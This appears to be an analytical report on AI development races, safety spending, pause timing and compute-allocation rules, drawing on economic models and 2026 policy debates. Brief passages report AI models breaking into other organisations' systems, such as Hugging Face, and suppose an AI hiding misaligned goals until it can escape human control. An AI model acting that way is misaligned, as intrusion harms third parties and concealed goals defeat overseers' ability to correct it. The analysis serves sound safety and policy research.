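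Competition didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from interrupting some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow capability development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that critics worry government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Bueno de Mesquita sees a commercial reason for companies to want common rules, which reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. Companies can therefore support regulation and still race until it takes effect.

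The agreement that followed covers safety but not the pace of development. On 29 September, the US president and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It states that turning these steps into law may make sense over time, but a law containing only these steps would still let each company choose its own pace.

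Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because companies gain as much from speed as before. The audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more or better safety work, though the compensation described above limits this effect. Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work, so it can't represent an auditor who discovers a dangerous system and persuades the company not to release it. Stopping that release could prevent a catastrophe even if every company kept racing.

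### When competitors hold back

Competition need not lower the safety tax if customers insist on safety, because θ may then be low or negative. Jensen and colleagues find that close competition does less harm in this case, because developers keep safety high even when their capabilities are similar. But customers reward only safety that they can observe and that affects them. A company will stop buying software that deletes its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe, since almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

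Fear of catastrophe could restrain the developers directly. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. In the example of the two firms, each would prefer not to build AGI if it could trust the other not to. Tan replies that this applies before a race starts, and that once a race is under way each side has to assume that the other will continue. They disagree about whether a developer that slows down can change what its rival does.

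Fudenberg and Koh let the rivals respond to each other. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, and the danger may grow with the gap. Each firm's profits grow at a rate *a* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *b* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, possibly rising, danger does.

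If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which the firms respond only to their current positions keeps both of them at the safe pace forever. The firms gain more from the extra growth of racing together than they lose from the danger. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)a, a firm does better not to race all the time, even against a rival that never slows down, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium, while keeping to the safe pace is. Between the two values, both outcomes are possible. With g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

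At an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle range, both firms would earn more by keeping to the safe pace together than by racing together. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races from the start. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the rival will match it. Each firm can encourage this by threatening to race forever if the other breaks away, and the threat is credible in this range because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

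Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries, so the same level of danger is more likely to lead to restraint, though it doesn't guarantee it. When danger rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal models for some time before releasing them, because it can build up a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the discount rate is 3, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Their formula then implies that firms can sustain the safe pace with a delay of up to 0.61 units if the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. They suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten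 the delay. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors but, as Gan notes, doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so it may not reassure rivals.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing more about rivals helps because firms can punish a rival that breaks away, and can do so sooner if they see it happening. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that such knowledge could increase the danger. Teams in their model choose only once how careful to be, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take to win.

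Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about their own profits, and they would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. But the model may make restraint look easier than it is, because both firms know where the safety level is and how dangerous it is to go beyond it. Real developers disagree about this. If one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.4, the second sees no reason to slow down, even if the first is guaranteed to slow down too. The first firm then faces a rival that will race whatever it does, and it races too because its own estimate is still below the boundary of 1.

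## Which periods of development carry the most risk

Competition can keep developers' actual safety tax below the required level. Risk is greatest when the gap between the two is widest, which is not necessarily when the required tax is highest. A developer that meets a required tax of 100% stays within its risk tolerance, but it exceeds that tolerance if its tax is 5% when 50% is required.

### When a developer falls short

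The illustrative curve that includes both research and ongoing safety work (R = 200, C₀ = 100 and a = 0.02) gives an idea of how long a shortfall can last. Suppose a developer always keeps its total safety effort at 25% of its total capability effort.

| Capability effort so far | Required tax | Gap in percentage points | Missing safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | none | none |
| 30 | 57% | 32 | 10 |
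| 100 | 102% | 77 | 77 |
| 231 | 75% | 50 | 115 |
| 500 | 40% | 15 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 22% | none | none |

The developer falls short from about C = 12 to C = 858. Its capability effort doubles 6.2 times over that stretch, which takes about three years if effort doubles every six months and about one year if it doubles every two months.

The gap in the tax is widest at C = 100, but the amount of missing safety work keeps growing until C is about 231. The required percentage is falling by then, but it applies to a much larger total.

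If a developer changes its tax during development, the widest gap between the tax it pays and the tax it needs can move a long way. If it pays 10% until an accident at C = 50 and then catches up fully by C = 100, the gap is widest at C = 50, where it needed 82%. If it instead meets the full 102% at the peak, then decides the problem is solved and spends nothing more on safety, the danger comes entirely after the peak. At C = 300, its tax will be 34%, but it needs 62%.

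The risk a gap creates depends on how strongly safety effort affects the odds of avoiding disaster. At the peak, the developer spending 25% on safety has done about a quarter of the required work. Under the odds formula from Jensen and colleagues, this shortfall raises a tolerated risk of 1% to about 2% if α is 0.5, and to about 14% if α is 2. A high α reduces the work needed to meet strict safety standards but makes falling short of them more dangerous.

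The total risk also depends on whether danger builds up with time or with progress. If the shortfall adds a hazard of 1% a month, the probability of catastrophe is about 31% over the three-year crossing and 12% over the one-year crossing. If it instead adds a hazard of 5% for each doubling of capability effort, the probability is about 27% however long the crossing takes.

### Danger by the month and danger by capability

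In the baseline of Gan's takeoff model, the second half of the capability index takes about 3 of the 18 months but accounts for three quarters of the cumulative hazard. The hazard per month is therefore about 15 times as high in the second half as in the first, but this ratio is much lower when progress is measured in units other than months.

| Measure of progress | Second half's share of the takeoff period | Hazard per unit, compared with the first half |
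|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 50% | 3 times |
| Compute spent on capability research | 33% | 6 times |
| Calendar time | 16% | 15 times |

The compute row follows from Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months. It is the closest of the three to Cotton-Barratt's horizontal axis, which measures cumulative effort.

Gan assumed that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the index, to set how steeply hazard rises with capability. If the two halves held equal shares, the hazard per month would still be about five times as high in the second half, because the developer moves through it much faster. The halfway point also depends on how Gan defines the index. It is the point at which AI makes capability research about 3.2 times as fast as at the start, and there is no independent reason to treat it as a midpoint of danger.

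With these assumptions, the hazard starts at about 0.5% a month, reaches 10% a month by month 15, and ends at 1.2 a month, a rate that would give a 70% probability of catastrophe if it lasted a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an AI Futures Project proposal to cap each company's risk at, for example, 1% a month. A lone developer on Gan's full-speed path would pass that cap in about month 6, after covering less than a tenth of the index. By that standard, the dangerous period lasts a year, although most of the danger comes in its last three months.

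A constant cut in capability research does little to lengthen those last three months. If the developer devotes only 7.7% of its compute to capability research, takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, but the equations imply that about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the safer first half.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner convert the hazard per unit of time into a hazard per unit of technology by dividing it by the speed of progress. They use this to show that moving faster through a dangerous period reduces the total danger, provided that the hazard depends only on existing technology. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum post about a similar model, questions that condition. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the commenter would expect the hazard to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. In the model, the hazard would stay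 the same and the total danger would keep growing.

Whether stopping would end a dangerous period therefore depends on how much of the danger is state hazard and how much is step hazard.

### A peak around superintelligence

Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. *Safety tax functions* states this view without arguing for it, and the essay's general argument for a peak doesn't show at what level of capability it would occur. He adds that the safety tax for AI is unusually changeable, because specific advances in AI might alter the available trade-offs.

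His view implies that the required safety tax is still rising when AI reaches human level and falls to a lower long-run level some way beyond it. When risk is highest also depends on how much safety work developers actually do. Developers that start to do substantial safety work only once their systems are clearly superhuman would run their largest risk before the required tax peaks.

An early fall in the required tax would be only weak evidence against his view, since he allows for several peaks. The evidence would be stronger if developers could hold a demanding safety standard fixed from human level well into superintelligence while needing less and less safety work relative to capability work. It would also count against his view if the required tax were still rising long after AI had become far more capable than people.

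### While AI takes over AI research

Others think the danger is greatest when AI systems automate the research that produces their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues this in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If companies race through this stage, he thinks it more likely than not that people will lose control, because they will have too little time to understand unfamiliar systems whose work they can no longer follow.

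His argument rests on how much time safety work takes. He expects that developers will need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different architecture. They may change their technical approach several times and do many training runs with each one. He accepts that safety taxes will include money, as when carmakers pay for seat belts, but he says they will also include time, and he doubts that anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

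Kokotajlo also worries about failures that stay hidden. An AI that understood its situation and had the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to. Developers would then lack the quick, reliable feedback that lets engineers fix most faults as they find them, so they might not realize they were doing too little safety work.

Incidents in 2026 suggest that some developers may already be doing less safety work than they need to. Kokotajlo regards the Hugging Face break-in as a real loss of control, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI released Astra after its testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. If that account is right, OpenAI failed any standard that requires evidence of safety before release, though this doesn't show how far it was from the safety tax needed to prevent a catastrophe.

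This position holds even if the required tax never peaks. If the amount of safety work required stayed level, the shortfall would still widen, because developers would have to complete years of sequential safety research while capability advanced in months. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, similarly warns that automated research could speed up capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, though it also says that the amount of acceleration is hard to predict.

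In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much automation will accelerate capabilities or whether it will pose severe risks. Limited compute, for example, could slow research even if automated researchers cost almost nothing. The paper reports that AI capabilities are doubling about every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If AI came to do most of the research and these doubling times didn't shorten, the case for a uniquely dangerous period would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if automation sped up safety research at least as much as capabilities research, including safety work that must be done in sequence.

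People who agree that this period is dangerous still disagree about how long it would take to get through it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that companies, even with AI's help, will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. He reads Anthropic's Dario Amodei as more hopeful that a slowdown within the United States could be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

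Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. If so, the automation that creates the danger would later help to end it, and the most dangerous period may be the one before people have such researchers and good reason to trust them.

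### Just after each new capability

The danger could also return many times. Geist and Lohn (2018), quoted in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), argue that the riskiest periods come immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking military targets or advising on whether to escalate a conflict. They expect errors and misunderstandings to be relatively likely during this "break-in period" and to become rarer with time and better technology.

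The required tax would then jump with each new capability and fall as people learn to use it. A developer that always puts the average required effort into safety would do too little after each jump and more than needed before the next. Raising the average level of effort helps less than being ready to move effort into safety at short notice, or doing the work before the capability arrives.

The pace of progress determines whether there are calmer periods between the peaks. If each break-in period lasts six months and an important new capability arrives once a year, people spend half their time in one. If a new capability arrives every three months, they are always in two at once. Rapid automation of AI research could therefore merge a series of short dangerous periods into one long one. The evidence for this view would look much like the evidence for the previous view.

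Geist and Lohn were writing about military uses, where commanders and engineers can learn from errors they notice. Their pattern is less likely to hold for misuse, because criminals also need time to learn what a new capability can do. It also fits hidden failures badly, since a system that conceals its goals may behave best when it is new and people are watching closely. Investigators could test the claim by recording how long each capability had been in use when an incident happened and how heavily people were using it. If incidents per use didn't fall as people gained experience, there would be little reason to expect the danger to pass.

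### Danger that persists or grows

Gan's baseline counts no danger after AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. But in the AI Futures Project's own plan for a slower path, as Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China agree to pause at that level in the mid-2030s, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Pausing there makes sense only if much of the danger lies beyond that level. Kokotajlo says nobody can really control AI systems now and that the problem gets worse as they surpass people. Even if the plan goes ahead, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

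*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers several ways humanity could die out, including sudden failures. In one case, the extinction rate rises gradually as the economy grows and never falls. In one version of this case, the rate rises in line with the logarithm of consumption, so steady percentage growth in consumption adds the same amount to the rate every year. In the other version, the rate rises with consumption but stays below a ceiling.

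Both versions can lead to a high cumulative risk of extinction even if the hazard starts low. Suppose, using invented rates, that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. After a century it is only 1% a year, but the cumulative probability of extinction is 39%, and after two centuries it is 86%. If the hazard instead levels off at 0.5% a year, every further century carries a 39% risk. There is no peak of danger to get through, because each period is at least as dangerous as the one before.

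This can happen if the required safety tax stays above the actual tax in the long run. Suppose the long-run level in the illustrative curve is 30% instead of 2%, and the developer's actual tax is still 25%. By C = 10,000, the required tax has fallen to 32%, far below its peak, but the developer is 700 units of safety work behind and falls further behind with every unit of capability. A permanent gap of a few percentage points can therefore matter more than a much wider temporary one.

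A long period without a catastrophe wouldn't refute the view that the hazard is growing, because a hazard of 0.5% a year gives a 95% chance of ten years without one. Near misses would be more informative. The view would become difficult to defend if developers kept deploying more capable systems without spending a larger share on safety, yet had fewer serious near misses each year while investigators looked just as hard for them.

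### Risk that falls as societies grow richer

The more optimistic economic view is the Kuznets curve mentioned earlier, in which risk first rises with wealth and then falls. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out when this happens. Their hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β.

A is the most that society could consume with its current technology, and x is the fraction of that amount it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, by spending on protection or forgoing risky technologies. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponents α and β, which are unrelated to the exponents in the compute formulas, set how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to x.

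Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, so the hazard can later fall only if society chooses a lower x. In this model, two conditions make long-term survival possible. First, β must be greater than α, so that society can reduce the hazard by putting all its additional income into safety without consuming less than before. Second, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, must be greater than 1. If γ is 1 or less, even the planner's optimal policy eventually leads to a catastrophe.

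Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with γ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. They choose the other values so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Under their formula, the hazard peaks at about 0.18% a year. It eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. They put the probability of survival from now on at about 65%. Only about 8% of the remaining cumulative hazard comes before the peak, so most of the risk in this simulation comes during the long decline afterwards.

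Its safety tax also behaves differently from Cotton-Barratt's. Society gives up nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, and then gives up a larger and larger share of what it could consume, without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that spending nothing at first is unrealistic, but say that a small change to the formula fixes this without affecting the long run. Risk therefore peaks before most of the safety spending happens. The planner doesn't see a shortfall in safety, because it prefers the extra consumption, but someone with a lower tolerance for risk would see a large one.

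There is some evidence that people pay more for safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes growth models of this kind as consistent with the data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the true sacrifice because it omits the cost of regulation and most work on smaller disasters. By contrast, they say, apparently nobody made such an effort three centuries ago.

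But even if people are willing to pay for more safety, *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards it. If AI developers' revenues rose for years while their safety tax stayed flat or fell despite growing danger, that would count against the idea that wealth alone will close the gap. It would also count against the idea if a rich society kept raising its safety spending and the hazard still rose.

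A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different objection, suspecting that the case for faster growth fails if the peak in risk from AI is high enough and still ahead. It would then be better to flatten the peak by keeping growth the same and spending a larger share on safety. If danger comes only from existing technology, a higher peak doesn't weaken the case for speed, because shortening a more dangerous period avoids more risk. But the objection has force if rapid progress is itself dangerous, or if safety researchers need the time.

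Timing may be a bigger problem for applying the model to AI. At 2% growth, people become about 3% richer in 18 months. If the takeoff period is as short as Gan assumes, it could end before greater wealth had much effect on how much people wanted to spend on safety. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, economies roughly double every year in the 2030s, which would make the effect much faster, but only because governments have already agreed to slow AI development.

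## When extra safety effort does the most good

Extra safety work doesn't necessarily do the most good during the most dangerous months of AI development. Earlier work can reduce more of the danger, because its findings can protect every later system. But researchers who wait can study systems more like the dangerous ones, with better AI to help them. A government or developer that can delay development for only a limited time, perhaps because a rival is a year behind, has to decide when to use that time.

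### Pausing early or late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares start dates for a 12-month pause during the 18-month takeoff period described earlier. During the pause, capability stays fixed while the developer moves its capability compute to safety research and gains safety knowledge about twice as fast as usual. Development then resumes at its original pace, a year late. Gan varies whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and how much early knowledge still applies to the final system. Every row of the table assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed.

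| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

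Tripled research productivity alone doesn't justify delaying the pause. If all the knowledge lasts, an immediate pause already removes 89% of every later hazard, so better research can remove little more. If half the knowledge stops applying by the end, an immediate pause removes only 67% of the final system's hazard, and it becomes worth waiting for more productive research. Gan's equations imply that in this case, pausing in month 9.2 leaves 39% more useful knowledge at every later capability level than pausing immediately. Only about 6% of the full-speed hazard comes before that month.

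Even then, pausing immediately gives up only 3 percentage points. Waiting too long is worse, because in the baseline a pause that starts after month 16.7 raises the risk. A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the best start in the last row moves to month 26, and an immediate pause gives up 6 points.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project says it cares most about slowing down late, when it thinks haste will be most dangerous and AI systems will be capable enough to help with alignment and governance. If such systems can do the work of thousands of researchers, Gan's assumed tripling may be far too low. But a late pause helps only if people can trust the systems' work and keep them under control while they do it.

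Dario Amodei argues that slowing capability gains could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that he also thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, an extra year would achieve more now than it would have then. If safety research keeps getting more productive, that is a reason to save some of the delay for later.

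In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes the best strategy in many cases as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers move quickly to AGI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In his multi-phase model of development, a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one.

In Gan's model, late pauses do badly because a highly capable system is dangerous every month it exists. Bostrom's pause looks safer if most of the danger begins with full deployment. That assumption may be too optimistic, because OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

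### Learning first and developing later

A regulator may want to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard must stay below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A developer at full speed would exceed the hazard limit from month 13.1 onwards.

Without safety work, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Given Gan's fitted safety yield, a developer that put all its compute into safety would need at least 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling, or about 5.8 halvings at 2.9 months each. The takeoff period may last longer than that, at 30 months, but the developer also needs compute to advance, and advancing adds step hazard. At full pace, this doubles the final hazard, so the developer needs one more halving.

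Gan's solution is a policy called learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety and holds capability constant. It then follows the full-speed path a year late, using as much capability compute at each stage as it would have without the delay.

Growing compute makes this possible. Suppose the developer starts with 100 units of compute and would have spent 50 of them on capability research. Compute doubles every six months, so a year later the developer has 400 units, and the same 50 units are 12.5% of the total. Both amounts then grow at the same rate, so 87.5% stays free throughout the replay. If all of that goes to safety, the tax on current spending is 700%, compared with 10% at full speed.

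The extra compute speeds up learning less than these shares suggest, because safety compute has diminishing returns. With 87.5% of compute on safety, the developer learns 2.59 times as fast as usual. If compute didn't grow, capability research would still need 50%, and the other 50% would let the developer learn 2.08 times as fast as usual. Compute growth also lets the regulator leave some compute for customers.

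At the fitted productivity of safety research, learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research is 0.69 times as productive, learn-then-replay barely keeps the hazard below the ceiling and leaves an 8% risk, compared with about 88% at full speed, calculated from the equations. Gan compares the 8% with the 75%, but the two figures assume different productivities.

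Much of the loss falls on customers, who receive nothing until month 30. They lose all the value of the service over two years and 13% of it over five. The five-year loss is smaller because Gan assumes that full service resumes after month 30, when better AI and more compute make it far more valuable. Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling while the developer has no revenue from customers. A real developer would probably need government money or very patient investors.

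A regulator that could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could ask for less. The least demanding version of the policy has 7.5 months of learning, followed by a replay that gives 21% of compute to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value but still lose about half of the two-year value. The risk is 8% at the fitted productivity.

Below 0.57 times the fitted productivity, no policy can keep both promises, because even 30 months spent entirely on safety research would not be enough. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan leaves open whether any policy can. These thresholds also depend on how much knowledge carries over to the final system. If only half does, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it would fail even if Gan's productivity estimate were exactly right.

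Nobody has measured this productivity, and even people who believe AI is less dangerous need to know it. If the full-speed risk is 25% and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the thresholds are still 0.57 and 0.69.

### Rules that a regulator could check

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. This is fairly simple to enforce, though companies could stockpile training data for later.

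Companies could then be required to allocate minimum shares of their compute, for example 70% to customers and 25% to safety research. They would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety compute. If a company used that compute for capability research, its competitors would benefit too, so auditors wouldn't have to decide exactly which research counts as safety.

Instead of these minimums, the government could impose the nine-month lag on research models. The group prefers the monthly risk cap as a long-term system, but it requires independent assessors who can competently estimate each company's risk.

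The example minimums leave 5% of compute for capability research. In Gan's equations, this lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 33, which is longer than a one-year delay allows. If the safety research also advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the period lasts about 28 months.

Most of the extra time comes at low capability levels. The group considers this a weakness of fixed allocations, but Gan finds that they work well. The table shows how much each rule reduces the probability of catastrophe in the baseline and under ten sets of assumptions, most of them about how safety research works. A negative number means that the rule increases risk. Gan adjusts every rule that causes delay so that the delay is exactly 12 months.

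| Rule | Baseline | Range across ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 points | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | 54.8 points | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| More safety compute, taken from customers, with no delay | 29.1 points | 7.4 to 43.7 |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | 12.3 points | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 10.5 points | −24.5 to 73.7 |
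| Older models for AI research | 6.8 points | −12.1 to 36.0 |

The amount of safety research matters at least as much as the delay. Both pauses last a year, but the one that moves compute to safety research reduces risk more than four times as much as the other. The minimum shares do well partly because they give safety research five times its usual compute from the start.

The cap on monthly risk is unreliable because it slows the developer late, when its systems are already dangerous. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected and the cap stays the same, obeying it delays the developer by 52 months instead of 12. Total risk rises by 20 percentage points, even though each month's risk stays under the cap. A monthly risk just below the cap would add up to a 77% risk over 30 months.

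This comparison undervalues the kind of cap that the AI Futures Project has in mind. Under that cap, assessors could reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but less efficient design, but in Gan's simulation the company can respond only by slowing down and moving compute.

A cap limits monthly danger but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while fixed allocations do the reverse. A regulator could also revise its rules as evidence arrives. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. This result supports flexible rules, but it concerns uncertainty about the dangers, not about how quickly safety research reduces them.

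A regulator could also require a constant allocation of compute, so that it wouldn't have to choose a date for extra safety work. Gan tests an allocation of 8% for capability, 50% for safety and 42% for customers, which is a safety tax of about 600%. It lowers risk in all ten versions and delays development by less than a year. Customers lose at most 45% of the value of the service over two years and at most 5% over five. But this allocation only keeps the hazard below 0.5 a month, which is ten times the ceiling in the main scenario.

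The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin now. An early start would give regulators practice and reduce the risk that officials recognise the milestone too late. But it would add more time before the milestone than during the more dangerous period after it.

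### Rivals and agreements

A rival's progress limits how long a country can pause AI development. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. It would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms, and China would have no new ones to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* reproduces the one-year estimate by modelling a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

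Gan's calibration provides another argument against late delays by one country. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap or a rule requiring older research models lowers the leader's own risk but raises the global risk. Both rules slow the leader near the end, so the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's.

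Developing AI faster may not protect the US lead over China either. The AI Futures Project points out that US companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. Slowing capability development while improving security might leave the US further ahead when the lead matters most.

An international agreement could allow much more time for safety work. The AI Futures Project published its plan for a slower path, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI outperforms top human experts, and resume in 2040. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if they had not intervened. The plan places its longest delay at the point when researchers have expert-level AI to help them.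 Gan's baseline can't be used to test this choice because it includes no danger beyond that level.

The authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. They think countries could verify compliance, because about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The monitoring hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

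Keeping the agreement in force could be harder. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, each country needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

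Verified safety research on both sides extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the monitoring cost extends it to 31.8. Doubling that cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and a pause near the start of the takeoff period, so they aren't a forecast of how long Plan A would last. But Plan A's five-year pause is almost twice as long as the longest of these limits.

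The growth in compute that makes learn-then-replay feasible therefore makes a long international pause less stable. If the agreement collapsed, companies could also use the accumulated compute for a very fast takeoff. Gan's model leaves out the extra danger of a takeoff that fast.

Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement worry more about algorithms than data centres. If researchers discovered how to run superintelligence on modest hardware, inspectors might never find a secret project. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but it also makes AI research public, which could spread such a discovery. One commenter would rather restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms keep improving. They think this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

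### What waiting costs

Bostrom objects that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because their risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

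(1 − x)·1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching. To find the best delay, suppose that the risk falls at a constant rate g as safety research continues. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. Waiting raises life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

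(m₀ − m₁)/(g + m₀).

The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50%.

| Fall in risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom reports the same pattern. Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest delays are worthwhile when research moves at a speed between these extremes. Giving less weight to future years favours a later launch, unless life afterwards would be much better than life now.

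*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today, and notes that including future generations can in theory justify very long delays if the delays reduce existential risk. A critic in the comments says the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defends the calculation as one component of a broader moral view.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a short delay can easily be worthwhile. An average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during an extra year. Gan's pause with extra safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 20 percentage points in all ten versions, far more than is needed to justify that year. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years. At the same death rate, about 22% of people alive today would die in that time. If the remaining risk under the plan is 15%, as Kokotajlo estimates, the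 delay raises the life expectancy of people alive today only if the risk without it is above about a third.
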